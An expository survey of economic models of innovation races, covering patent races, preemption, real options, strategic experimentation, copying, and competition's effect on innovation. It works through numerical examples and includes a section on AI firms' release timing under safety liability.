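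Dropping the assumption that labs' discovery dates are independent can strengthen or weaken the case that races bring discoveries too early. If shared luck makes two labs likely to finish within weeks of each other, society gains very little from hurrying, and the case is stronger. But firms also choose how similar their research is. Suppose one approach works with probability 60 percent and another, independent of it, with probability 40 percent. Two labs on the same approach succeed or fail together, and if both labs succeed, they split the prize. If both take the better approach, each expects 30 percent of the prize, and a lab that switched would expect only 28 percent. So both stay, and the chance that at least one makes the discovery is 60 percent, compared with 76 percent if they took different approaches.

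Dasgupta and Maskin prove in a more general setting that firms choose projects that are too similar. In this setting, a project costs more or is less likely to succeed the further it is from the obvious approach. When a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, it becomes more likely that one firm will succeed when the other fails, but the firm ignores the part of this benefit that goes to its rival. This result works against their finding on speed, so they leave open whether competition leads to too much research overall.

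If the firms are not identical, the haste can disappear. Suppose one firm's costs are more than three times the other's at every date. The higher-cost firm cannot break even before year 21, so it stays out. The other firm then has no one to race and picks year 21, the same date a planner free to choose between the firms would pick.

The last assumption is that the planner cannot close one of the labs. The symmetric planner spreads the two labs over many dates partly because they would duplicate each other if they aimed for the same one. A planner who could close one lab would have the other aim for year 21 with certainty, which would raise the surplus from 187 million to 233 million. The race is still six years faster on average. But it is no longer ahead at every date, because the planner's lab is certain to have finished by year 21 and there is a one in nine chance that neither racing firm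 has.

If labs that pooled their results could reach any given date for 45 percent less, the planner would aim for year 15, the same as the average in the race. With larger savings, the planner would want the discovery sooner than the race delivers it. But merging labs may have a drawback, since Letina finds in *The road not taken* that a merger reduces duplication but also reduces the variety of projects that firms develop.

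### Whether rivals also take too much risk

Before Whitmeyer, economists usually studied the spread of outcomes separately from the average. They asked whether firms in a winner-takes-all race choose riskier projects than a planner would, when the riskier project is no better on average. A planner would also favor risk, because society uses only the best result and loses little from a bad one, and economists disagree about whether firms favor it even more.

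Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which a firm gains more than society does from taking a risk. A rival's product will have a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The firm can choose the same range or a range from 3 to 6. The firm with the better product wins a prize equal to that product's quality, and society's benefit is the same amount. Choosing the wider range raises society's expected benefit by 0.22 and the firm's expected prize by 0.28. The difference comes from the rival, which would almost surely win with a quality close to 5 if the firm chose the narrow range but often loses with that quality if the firm chooses the wide one. Their general result requires that the chance of very good outcomes not fall off too quickly.

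Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, showed that when the distribution of possible discovery dates is symmetric, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more. For that case, the result contradicts Dasgupta and Stiglitz's earlier argument that competing firms might take too little risk.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk that is best for society depends on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how risk-averse the decision-makers are. They also found that neither firms nor society cares about correlation between projects for its own sake. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, used a simple contest model of product innovation and found that competing firms take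 too little risk, contrary to much of the earlier theory.

So whether racing firms take too much or too little risk depends on the model, even when the winner takes everything. If two independent firms choose a wider spread around the same average date, the first discovery comes sooner on average, because only the earlier of the two dates counts. Excessive risk would then be a second reason for a race to bring a discovery too early. But a race can be too fast without being too risky. In the linear-cost example, the firms and the planner choose the same spread of dates, but the race starts 11 years sooner.

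## Racing to be first when the date can be chosen

Whitmeyer's firms choose their plans without seeing each other's. With many innovations, firms have less to guess about. They know how to make the product and what it will cost, each can see whether the other has moved, and they are only waiting for the market to grow enough to pay for it. Barzel (1968) studied this choice of when to innovate in *Optimal timing of innovations*.

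Suppose an innovation costs 100 million dollars whenever someone makes it. It would bring benefits of 2 million a year at today's market size, and the market grows by 3 percent a year. The discount rate is 5 percent. Waiting a year saves the interest on 100 million, which is 5 million, and gives up 2 million of benefits, so a planner waits. In general, if the innovation costs $I$ and the yearly benefits are $b_0e^{gt}$, with $g$ below $r$, innovating at date $T$ is worth

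$$\left(\frac{b_0e^{gT}}{r-g}-I\right)e^{-rT}$$

today. This is highest when $b_0e^{gT}=rI$, which in the example means benefits of 5 million a year. At 3 percent growth, that takes about 30.5 years.

Now let two firms compete, with the first to innovate collecting all the benefits forever. If both planned to wait the 30.5 years, the innovation would by then be worth 250 million, a profit of 150 million. Either firm would rather move a day earlier and be sure of winning, so the other would move a day before that, and so on. This is preemption, which means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. It stops only when there is no profit left to take, at

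$$b_0e^{gT}=(r-g)I.$$

In the example this is 2 million a year, so one of the firms innovates today. The race is early by

$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{r}{r-g}=\frac{\ln 2.5}{0.03}\approx 30.5\text{ years}.$$

The planner's choice would have been worth about 33 million in today's money, while the race is worth nothing. Only one firm spends anything in this race, and the whole loss comes from its spending too soon. In Loury's model, by contrast, much of the surplus went on extra labs.

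All this assumes full capture. If the winner receives only a share $\gamma$ of the benefits, the firms break even when $\gamma b_0e^{gT}=(r-g)I$, so the race is too early only if

$$\gamma>1-\frac{g}{r},$$

which is 40 percent in the example. A single firm with no rival would wait until its own share of the benefits reached 5 million a year.

| Capture share | Two rivals | Single firm with no rival |
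|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30.5 years early | on time |
| 50 percent | 7.4 years early | 23.1 years late |
| 40 percent | on time | 30.5 years late |
| 25 percent | 15.7 years late | 46.2 years late |
| 10 percent | 46.2 years late | 76.8 years late |

Rivalry brings the innovation forward by 30.5 years in every row of the table. This is purely a loss to society when the innovator captures all of the social benefit, but when it captures only 40 percent, rivalry exactly corrects the delay that would occur with a single firm.

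The threshold also depends on how fast the benefits grow. It is 80 percent at 1 percent growth and 20 percent at 4 percent growth, so a race is most likely to be premature when waiting would bring the largest gains. If waiting helps because the cost falls by 3 percent a year while the benefits stay constant, the race is 15.7 years early with full capture, and the threshold is 62.5 percent.

*Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) reaches a compatible result in a model where a regulator sets the cost of imitation. When demand grows slowly and steadily, and imitators would otherwise enter more than is good for society, the best available policy may be to block imitation completely and let the firms race to the break-even point. A regulator who ignored the race to innovate could set protection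 much too low.

### When the loser can still follow

In Barzel's model, the loser gets nothing, but a firm that adopts a new technology second may still do well. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this case in 1985, and Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (published in 2002), builds on their argument. If leading is worth more than following at the planned date, the firm due to follow will adopt earlier to become the leader. If following is worth more, the firm due to lead will wait. With two identical firms, the date settles where leading and following are worth the same. The leader gets a period of extra profit, but adopts so early that it ends up no better off than its rival. If following is worth nothing, leading must be worth nothing too, which is Barzel's case. Weeds notes that the argument works only for two firms, and that three or more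 identical firms can end up with different payoffs.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that there are sometimes other equilibria besides a race. In an invented example, two firms each earn 5 million a year from an old technology, and a new one costs 100 million. At today's market size, a firm that adopted alone would earn 7 million a year and its rival would earn 4 million. If both adopted, each would earn 6 million. All these earnings grow by 3 percent a year, and the discount rate is again 5 percent.

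In the race, one firm adopts in year 7 and the other in year 31. Each is about 11 million worse off, in today's money, than if the technology did not exist. The leader pays 100 million very early, mostly to take business from its rival, and the rival loses that business for 24 years.

But the firms can also both wait until year 54, which leaves each about 10 million better off. Neither gains by adopting earlier, because the other would soon follow and both would have paid too early, so waiting together is also an equilibrium. It stops being one if adopting first is profitable enough. If a firm that adopted alone would earn 9 million instead of 7 million, it could gain 22 million by adopting in year 7, and the firms would no longer both wait.

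Year 54 also maximises the firms' joint profit. It is the best date for society only if customers gain nothing from the new technology. If they gain a lot, year 54 could be far too late, and even year 7 might not be too early.

### When waiting keeps an option open

In these examples everyone knows how the market will grow. In Weeds's model, the value of the prize rises and falls unpredictably. Two firms compete for a patent, and as in Loury's model, each pays a fixed cost at the start and then has a constant hazard of discovery, but here each firm chooses when to start.

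A firm cannot get its money back once it has invested, so it has a reason to wait even when starting would be profitable on average. If the patent loses value in the meantime, a firm that has waited can stay out. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option, after the financial contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. This option is worth more when the patent's value fluctuates more.

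Competition can make both firms hurry, because a rival threatens the option, but Weeds shows that it can also make them wait longer. The table applies her formulas to projects that cost 100 million each to start and succeed at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the patent's value has no trend. Each entry is the patent value, in millions, at which research begins. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in that value.

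| | Volatility of 22 percent | Volatility of 63 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A single project breaks even | 150 | 150 |
| One firm with no rival starts | 300 | 874 |
| Cooperating firms start the first project | 301 | 1,000 |
| Cooperating firms start the second project | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| Rivals start, one after the other | 172 and 375 | 308 and 750 |
| Rivals wait and start together | not an equilibrium | 1,457 |

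When volatility is low, fear of preemption leads the first rival to start when the patent is worth 172 million, not much above break-even, whereas cooperating firms would wait until it was worth 301 million. If volatility is zero and discovery is immediate, the formulas reduce to Barzel's two dates.

With high volatility, the rivals may both wait until the patent is worth 1,457 million, well past the value at which cooperating firms would have started their first project. Each holds back because it expects the other to react if it starts. Once one firm starts, it could make the discovery at any time, which makes its rival's option to wait less valuable, so the rival soon starts too. The first firm would get only a short time alone before a race that neither wanted yet. Weeds compares the firms to distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

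In some cases the delay becomes permanent. If the patent's value has no trend, the chance that it ever climbs from 150 million to 1,000 million is 15 percent, and the chance that it reaches 1,457 million is about 10 percent. If the rivals do start, they start together, so the second project begins sooner than cooperating firms would want. In this equilibrium, research therefore starts too late, and once it starts there is too much of it.

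The one-after-the-other race remains an equilibrium at high volatility. Weeds expects firms to settle on the late start because both prefer it. But they need some confidence in each other, because a firm that expects its rival to move at 308 million has good reason to move then too. She finds that the late start is possible more often when volatility or the discount rate is higher, and less often when the hazard rate is higher.

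Her main benchmark is the firms' joint profit. She argues that the cooperative plan is also best for society if the patent-holder always receives the same proportion of the social benefit. But the size of that proportion matters too. If it is one half, each project is worth twice as much to society as to the patent-holder, for the same cost, so a planner would start at half the patent values shown for cooperating firms. In the low-volatility column, the rivals' first project starts too early for society only if the proportion is above about 57 percent.

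Weeds points out that competition authorities usually ask firms that want to pool their research to show that they will fund projects that would not otherwise happen yet. But where a race would start too early, pooling helps because the firms would postpone research.

### When to publish or release

A firm that has made a discovery has to decide when to reveal it. Waiting lets the firm improve the work, but a rival may patent or publish first. Hopenhayn and Squintani model this decision in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016). Each firm pays for research until it has a breakthrough, which its rivals cannot see. As the firm develops the breakthrough, its value grows at a slowing rate until some firm files for a patent.

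A simplified version shows how fear of preemption makes a firm file earlier. With no rival, a firm should file when the growth rate of the invention's value has fallen to the discount rate $r$. If a rival has a hazard $\lambda$ of filing first and taking everything, the firm files when the growth rate has fallen to $r+\lambda$. Suppose the value grows with the square root of development time and the discount rate is 5 percent. With no rival, the firm develops the invention for ten years before filing. If a rival has a hazard of 0.2 a year, the firm files after two years, and the invention's present value is a third lower.

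Other incentives encourage firms to file too late. As in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm ignores the research costs it saves its rivals by ending the race. Filing also gives other firms something to build on. A firm that expects to take part in the next race shares in that benefit, so a firm that may drop out has less reason to file.

To see which force is stronger in a real industry, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to summary statistics on American seed breeding in the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the best research time was 43 percent longer than the time firms took, and the seeds they patented delivered only 62 percent of the social value available. Weaker patents would raise welfare by 46 percent, almost entirely by reducing the number of firms from four to two. If the number of firms stayed the same, the gain would be only 5 percent. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement,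 because nobody observed how the value of a seed grew during development. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead chose the growth that best matched the observed research times and rates of return. They also say that no systematic empirical study had assessed how much this fear of preemption matters.

Scientists face a similar choice, since credit usually goes to whoever publishes first. In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti model researchers who have an idea in private and decide how long to let it mature. Because researchers don't know whether a competitor has had the same idea, they risk losing priority by waiting, so they publish sooner, and with less mature work, than they would without competitors. The race may not bring the discovery itself any earlier, but it cuts short the work that would have made it more valuable.

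In the working paper *AI Safety and Competition* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model two firms deciding when to release AI systems that may be unsafe. Both firms already have the technology, so the results concern the timing of release rather than discovery. Each firm can release its system in the first of two periods, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. If a system released in the first period proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it, but only after one period of harm. If both systems are safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

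Suppose a safe system earns 100 million per period if it serves the whole market. An unsafe one costs its owner 1 billion in liability if it serves the whole market, or 500 million if it serves half. Each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and private tests are perfect. Both periods count equally, and a firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market.

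If both firms test first, each expects to earn 47 million. If both release at once, each expects 42 million. But a firm that releases while its rival tests expects 54 million and leaves the rival with 30 million. So each firm does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, even though they would have learned everything they needed to know by testing. If the first mover keeps only 60 percent, a firm wants to release early only if it expects its rival to, so both firms testing and both releasing at once are equilibria. At 55 percent, both test.

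When tests are perfect, firms are more likely to rush the more similar their systems are. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. Choi and colleagues show that a release that is too early to maximize the firms' joint profit is also too early for society if an unsafe system would do enough harm and the two periods count equally. Raising liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still has its own reason to go first.

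When private tests reveal little and the systems are very similar, a firm may learn most about its own system from its rival's release. Each firm may then wait for the other to release first, even when both would earn more if they released at once. In the cases that Choi and colleagues work through with liability equal to profit, firms may release too soon when the risk that the systems are unsafe is at the lower end of the range considered. At higher risks, too few firms release in the first period. At the highest risks, neither firm releases early, which is also best for their joint profit.

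## How competition can delay discovery

Competition can slow research when a firm falls behind and gives up, though firms cannot fall behind in this way in Loury's model and similar models. It can also slow research when rivals can copy a success, or when they leave the winner little profit from it.

### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied races in which a firm's past work brings it closer to the discovery. Suppose a discovery takes four steps and is worth $100 million to whoever makes it. In each period, a firm can take one step for $10 million or two steps for $24 million. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are level, the winner is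 random.

A firm with no rival takes one step at a time and finishes after four periods, at a cost of 40 million. If two firms start level, each takes two steps at a time and finishes in two periods. Each spends 48 million for an even chance at the prize, so each expects a profit of only 2 million.

If one firm gets two steps ahead, the other quits. Even at full speed, the trailing firm would still be a step behind after the next period, because the leader takes at least one step in that time, and a firm that is one step behind can expect no profit. With its rival gone, the leader goes back to taking one step at a time.

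A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes tries to catch up. When the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, the follower quits 72 percent of the time. The leader pays for two steps 52 percent of the time, although it needs only one, because otherwise the follower could count on catching up.

In another of their models, any lead at all is enough to make the rival quit. The longer a firm has spent on research, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any given moment, and the prize is large enough to make research profitable for one firm but not for two. Suppose one firm starts a day early. If both carried on, both would lose money at first, but the early firm would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on it would never quit, so the other firm would have to. The follower foresees this and quits immediately,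 even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

Harris and Vickers (1985) similarly find, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. The rival affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

In these models, the follower's discouragement cancels the haste that business stealing would cause, but it does not delay discovery beyond the date a single firm would reach. If the winner captures the discovery's full value, the follower's exit mostly saves money that would have been wasted, but if the winner captures only a tenth, the exit removes a rival that might have made the slow leader work faster.

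### How a follower can stay in the race

A follower has a reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, and a follower that is lucky in the first can take the lead. Suppose a firm makes a preliminary invention at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, then turns it into a patentable design at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. Research costs 5 million a year in both stages, the patent is worth 100 million and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm alone in the second stage expects a discounted profit of 60 million, while two firms in that stage expect 33 million each.

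Before either firm has the preliminary invention, each has a 10 percent chance each year of gaining 60 million. That chance is worth 6 million a year, more than the 5 million it costs to try, so both firms race, and one succeeds in five years on average instead of ten. The other firm then has a 10 percent chance each year of gaining only 33 million. That is worth 3.3 million a year, less than the cost, so it quits. The winner needs another five years to finish, as it would have without a rival.

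A planner who valued the discovery at 100 million would also close the lagging lab at that point. The planner would keep the lab open if the discovery were worth more than about 590 million to society, in which case the winner would capture less than 17 percent of its value.

Hidden progress also keeps followers in the race. In the four-step race, a firm one step behind can draw level before the leader notices. If firms saw each other's progress twice as often, a follower would compete only when it was within half a step. If they saw it immediately, any lead would end the race. Firms may therefore care a good deal about what they reveal. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a firm that solves the first stage discloses its solution only if it succeeds early in the race, before a certain date.

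In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) let firms adjust their spending as the lead changes. They split Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay as they go, into two equally difficult stages. The table applies their equations to the earlier example, in which the prize is 100 million and spending $x$ million a year gives a hazard of $0.05\sqrt{x}$.

| Position in the race | First firm, millions a year | Second firm, millions a year |
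|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished the first stage | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only the first firm has finished it | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Both have finished it | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| First firm has no rival, first stage | 0.6 | – |
| First firm has no rival, second stage | 2.1 | – |

The leader spends over seven times as much as the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes.

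In the table, the follower stays in the race, but only just. If keeping a lab open also cost 350,000 dollars a year, the firm that fell behind would quit. Discovery would still take about 25 years on average, compared with 38 for a single firm, because both firms compete for the first stage. Grossman and Shapiro found that the remaining firm does not always slow down after its rival quits. It has less competition, but being closer to the prize makes further effort more valuable.

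In other models, the follower tries harder than the leader. In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, what a firm has already learned keeps adding to its chance of success at any moment, so a leader can cut back. When this chance rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always outspends the leader. When knowledge has increasing returns, the follower may at first spend less. In one simulation where the follower starts with no knowledge and the leader with plenty, the follower wins 14 percent of the races that end almost immediately, but 28 percent of all races. Doraszelski gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it.

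A follower may also fight on to avoid a penalty for losing. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, adds such a penalty and finds that the follower makes a last stand. In *Fighting for Lemons*, each rival has private information about the prize's value. Losing a round suggests that the other side believes the prize is valuable, which partly makes up for being behind.

Laboratory experiments give the discouragement theory only limited support. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental test of the 1987 model of the same title, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did find that average effort was highest when players were tied. It seems safer to expect level rivals to compete fiercely than to expect a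 small lead to end the competition.

### When rivals can copy a success

When firms can copy each other's discoveries, each may hope that a rival succeeds first, whereas in a patent race it would fear this. Suppose a trial costs 6 million and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success would be worth 50 million to each of two firms, because either could copy the other at once. On average, the trial would bring 5 million to the firm that pays for it and 10 million to the two firms combined, so neither firm tries even though they would gain together. A firm with the market to itself would earn the whole 100 million from a success and would run the trial, so in this example adding a rival prevents the discovery.

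The problem is harder when nobody knows whether the idea can work, because then failures are informative too. Economists call this strategic experimentation. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), each player divides its effort between a safe activity and a risky one, and sees everyone else's results. The paper's examples are health authorities testing a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site.

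Suppose the safe activity earns a firm $s=1$ million a year. The risky one either never works or gives each firm that uses it full-time a success worth 10 million at a rate of $\lambda=0.2$ a year, which averages $g=2$ million a year. With a discount rate $r$, $N$ cooperating firms should stop experimenting when the probability that the risky activity works has fallen to

$$p_N^*=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s},\qquad \mu=\frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

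At a discount rate of 5 percent, a single firm should give up when the probability that the risky activity works falls to 17 percent. Two firms should continue until it falls to 10 percent, because both benefit from a success. But in the symmetric equilibrium they give up at 17 percent, as a single firm would. If they start at even odds, they put in a combined eight years of work instead of the optimal eleven. When the risky activity does work, they fail to discover this 20 percent of the time instead of 11 percent.

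Rivals also work more slowly as they lose hope of success, since each would like the other to do the testing. According to *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), adding players broadly raises total experimentation while everyone experiments full-time, but lowers it once players divide their time between experimenting and other work.

A firm may keep going despite this, because its results could persuade others to experiment again. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) explains that this gives the firm a reason to continue only if the others' later experiments would be useful to it. In the example they would not be, because the first success settles the question.

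Secrecy about results can also help. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see what others try but not the results. A player can hide that it has not succeeded so that others keep experimenting, and total experimentation is always higher than when results are public.

Success sometimes slows research. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) models people who choose between using a shared technology and improving it. A mediocre improvement makes using the technology more attractive, and everyone may then cut back on research so sharply that overall progress suffers.

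*Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) shows how copying can cause long delays even when trials cost nothing. Suppose two firms have different projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success. Trying a project commits a firm to it. A successful project is worth 100 million to a firm that uses it alone, or 50 million to each firm if both use it.

A firm that goes first expects 5 million dollars, because its rival will copy a success. A firm that goes second expects 14 million, of which 5 million comes from the chance to copy and 9 million from its own project if the first one fails. Each therefore waits for the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm's hazard rate of going first is just high enough to leave the other indifferent between trying and waiting. Waiting a year costs the interest on 5 million, or 250,000 dollars, so the hazard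 rate times the 9 million gained by going second must also equal 250,000 dollars a year. That gives a rate of 0.028 a year for each firm, and an average wait of 18 years before either firm tries.

If both firms tried immediately and neither copied, they would together expect 20 million instead of 10 million. A patent could achieve this by making a copier pay the inventor more than 40 million, because copying would then be worth less than the 10 million a firm expects from its own project. When sharing a success reduces its value only a little, it is better for one firm to go first and the other to copy. A patent payment can encourage a firm to go first without stopping the other from copying. Subsidies typically cannot achieve the same result, because a patent payment goes only to a firm whose success others copy.

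Wu's *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds a dividing line like the one in Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, but for how long firms keep trying. They persist too long if a breakthrough leaves the losers worse off than carrying on with their ordinary business, and give up too early if it leaves them better off. If the losers are compensated exactly for their loss, firms do the amount of research that is best for them jointly. For example, if losing cuts a firm's profits by half a million a year forever, the right compensation at a discount rate of 5 percent is a one-off payment of 10 million.

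In Wu's analysis, the size of the winner's prize does not affect whether firms stop research too early or too late, and adding firms makes either error worse. Free riding therefore outweighs business stealing when a firm is better off if a rival succeeds than if no one does. But Wu measures these errors against what would maximize the firms' joint profit. If customers would also gain a lot, research can stop too early for society even when a rival's success leaves the other firms worse off.

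### How competition changes the size of the prize

Competition affects how much an invention is worth to its inventor, even if nobody can copy it. Kenneth Arrow made the classic argument for this in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist gains less from inventing something better than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

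Suppose that at a price of $P$ dollars, buyers want $100-P$ million units of a product a year, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 60 dollars to 40. A monopolist's yearly profit would rise from 400 million dollars to 900 million, a gain of 500 million. In a competitive industry, the price starts at 60 dollars and nobody makes a profit. An inventor with exclusive use of the invention could keep the price at 60 dollars, sell 40 million units and earn 800 million dollars a year. If everyone could use the invention freely, society would gain 1 billion dollars a year. Both inventors would gain less than society, so both have too little incentive to invent, and the monopolist has less incentive than the inventor in the competitive industry.

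This assumes that no one else will make the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may have more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. If a newcomer would otherwise get the invention and take the whole market, the monopolist will earn 900 million with the invention and nothing without it, so it will outbid a newcomer that expects to earn 800 million.

Competition after the discovery discourages research. If two firms had the new method and undercut each other, the price would fall to 40 dollars. Buyers would get the whole benefit, and neither firm would earn anything to pay for its research. A firm's incentive to do research depends on the difference between its profit with the invention and its profit without it, and fiercer competition can lower both profits.

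In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues model industries with two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. When the firms are level, fierce competition leaves them with little profit, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. But when one firm is behind, fierce competition lowers its reward for catching up. The leader does no research, because if it advanced, the other firm would automatically move up a step too.

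The next table gives an example in which a leader earns 50 million a year and a laggard earns nothing. Research with a hazard (rate of success) of $n$ a year costs $50n^2$ million, imitation adds 0.3 to a laggard's hazard at no cost, and discounting is negligible. Steps by which a laggard catches up count as innovations.

| Yearly profit of each firm when level | Hazard of each level firm | Hazard of a laggard | Share of time level | Innovations per decade |
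|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42 percent | 7.9 |
| 12.5 million | 0.62 | 0.60 | 33 percent | 8.0 |
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27 percent | 7.9 |

When competition is weak, the firms stay level for longer, so giving them a stronger reason to pull ahead increases innovation more. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon gets ahead, and the other, with little incentive to catch up, stays behind most of the time. Innovation therefore first rises with competition and then falls, although the difference is tiny in this example.

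Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in data on British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Later tests have been less consistent. Juan Correa reanalysed the same data in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (2012) and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, after which there was no clear relationship. Aamir Hashmi, in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. He suggested that the results differed because British firms were closer to one another technologically.

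The theory's two effects have better support individually. In laboratory experiments that Aghion and three colleagues published in 2018, fiercer competition made firms level with their rivals invest more and laggards invest less. So the overall effect in an industry is hard to predict without knowing how far apart its firms are technologically. The theory is about how hard firms compete to sell their products, which can change while the number of firms doing research stays the same.

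The last table lists the effects of adding a rival. "Later" means later than without that rival, which may still be too early for society.

| Situation | Effect of an added rival on the discovery date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes the prize and past research does not matter | Earlier, under the usual stability conditions | Total research rises |
| Firms choose a whole spread of dates, with linear costs | Later | Each firm aims for early dates less often |
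| Firms can see a lead that nobody can overturn, and the prize supports only one firm | Little or none | The follower quits |
| Luck or hidden progress can change who leads | Earlier, at least until one firm pulls clear | Level firms compete hard |
| Rivals can copy for free, and a firm's own share of the benefit does not cover the cost of a trial | Later or never | Each firm hopes another will pay |
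| Rivals can learn from each other's trials, and the idea still looks promising | Earlier | Every firm experiments full-time |
| Rivals can learn from each other's trials, and hopes are fading | Later | Each firm leaves more of the testing to others |
| The rival competes only with the old product | Earlier | The innovator has less old profit to lose |
| The rival will also sell the new product | Later | The innovator earns less from it |
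| The prize fluctuates a lot, and firms expect one start to set off a race | Possibly later | Each firm holds back |

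## What studies of industries, science and laboratories have measured

We need measurements as well as theory to tell which of these situations real research resembles. They can help answer three questions: whether competition brings a discovery earlier, whether the discovery then comes earlier than is best for society, and whether firms spend more than they need to reach it by that date. Most studies address only one of these. The best-known estimates measure how much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps. They don't directly answer any of the three questions, but they show how strongly incentives favour too little research.

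### How much of the value innovators keep

William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He examined how far productivity gains had raised profits instead of lowering prices. He estimated that innovators initially capture about 7 percent of the gain, and that this share shrinks by roughly a fifth each year as others catch up. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value.

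A capture share of 2.2 percent suggests that discoveries generally come too late. But at a discount rate of 5 percent, a firm with that share has too strong a motive to win if its closest rival is less than about five months behind. The 2.2 percent figure is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody hoped to sell. Profits can also be low because firms raced. If Nordhaus measured profits after subtracting research costs, a large prize that firms had mostly spent on racing would look the same as a small one.

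Other economists estimate the yearly return on research. Studies before 1998 put the return to society at 30 percent or more. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) used a model of a growing economy to interpret these estimates. They found that the estimates are a lower bound, and that the best amount of research is at least two to four times the actual amount. Roughly, research is worth expanding until its return falls to that of other investments, and 30 percent is about four times an ordinary return of 7 percent.

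Estimates like these depend on tracing who benefits from whose research, and Jones and Summers, in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid this by using totals for the whole economy. If research costs a share $s$ of national income and raises income permanently by a fraction $g$ each year, the ratio of benefits to costs at a discount rate $r$ is

$$\frac{g/r}{s}.$$

With $g$ at 1.8 percent, $r$ at 5 percent and $s$ at 2.7 percent, a dollar of research yields about 13 dollars of benefits. Allowing for delays and the cost of new equipment lowers the ratio, but it stays well above 1. Business stealing cannot inflate this estimate, because one firm's gain and another's loss cancel in national income. But the ratio is an average over all research. It would be just as high if the last tenth of the spending had achieved nothing, so it cannot show whether one more laboratory is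 worth its cost.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, modeled how research responds to incentives. In their model, two forces lead firms to do too little research: inventors capture only part of what buyers gain, and later researchers build on their work for free. Two other forces lead firms to do too much: new products take profits from old ones, and firms duplicate each other's work, partly because they race for patents.

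The model represents duplication by making the flow of new designs proportional to $R^\lambda$, where $R$ is total research spending and $\lambda$ is at most 1. Each firm expects its spending to be as productive as the average, but the last dollar yields only $\lambda$ times the average because it makes everyone else's research a little less productive. If $\lambda$ is one half, the economy must quadruple its research spending to double its discoveries, and a firm expects its last dollar to add twice as much as it does.

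Jones and Williams then chose values for the model that fit data on growth, research and profit margins. Without taxes or subsidies, the economy typically did too little research, mainly because inventors captured too little of what buyers gained. It did too much only when duplication was extremely strong and the interest rate was very high. The model leaves out imitation and the difficulty of raising money for research, both of which would increase the shortfall. So discoveries in general probably come later than a planner would choose. But the model uses a single number for duplication across the whole economy, and no one measured that number by observing actual races.

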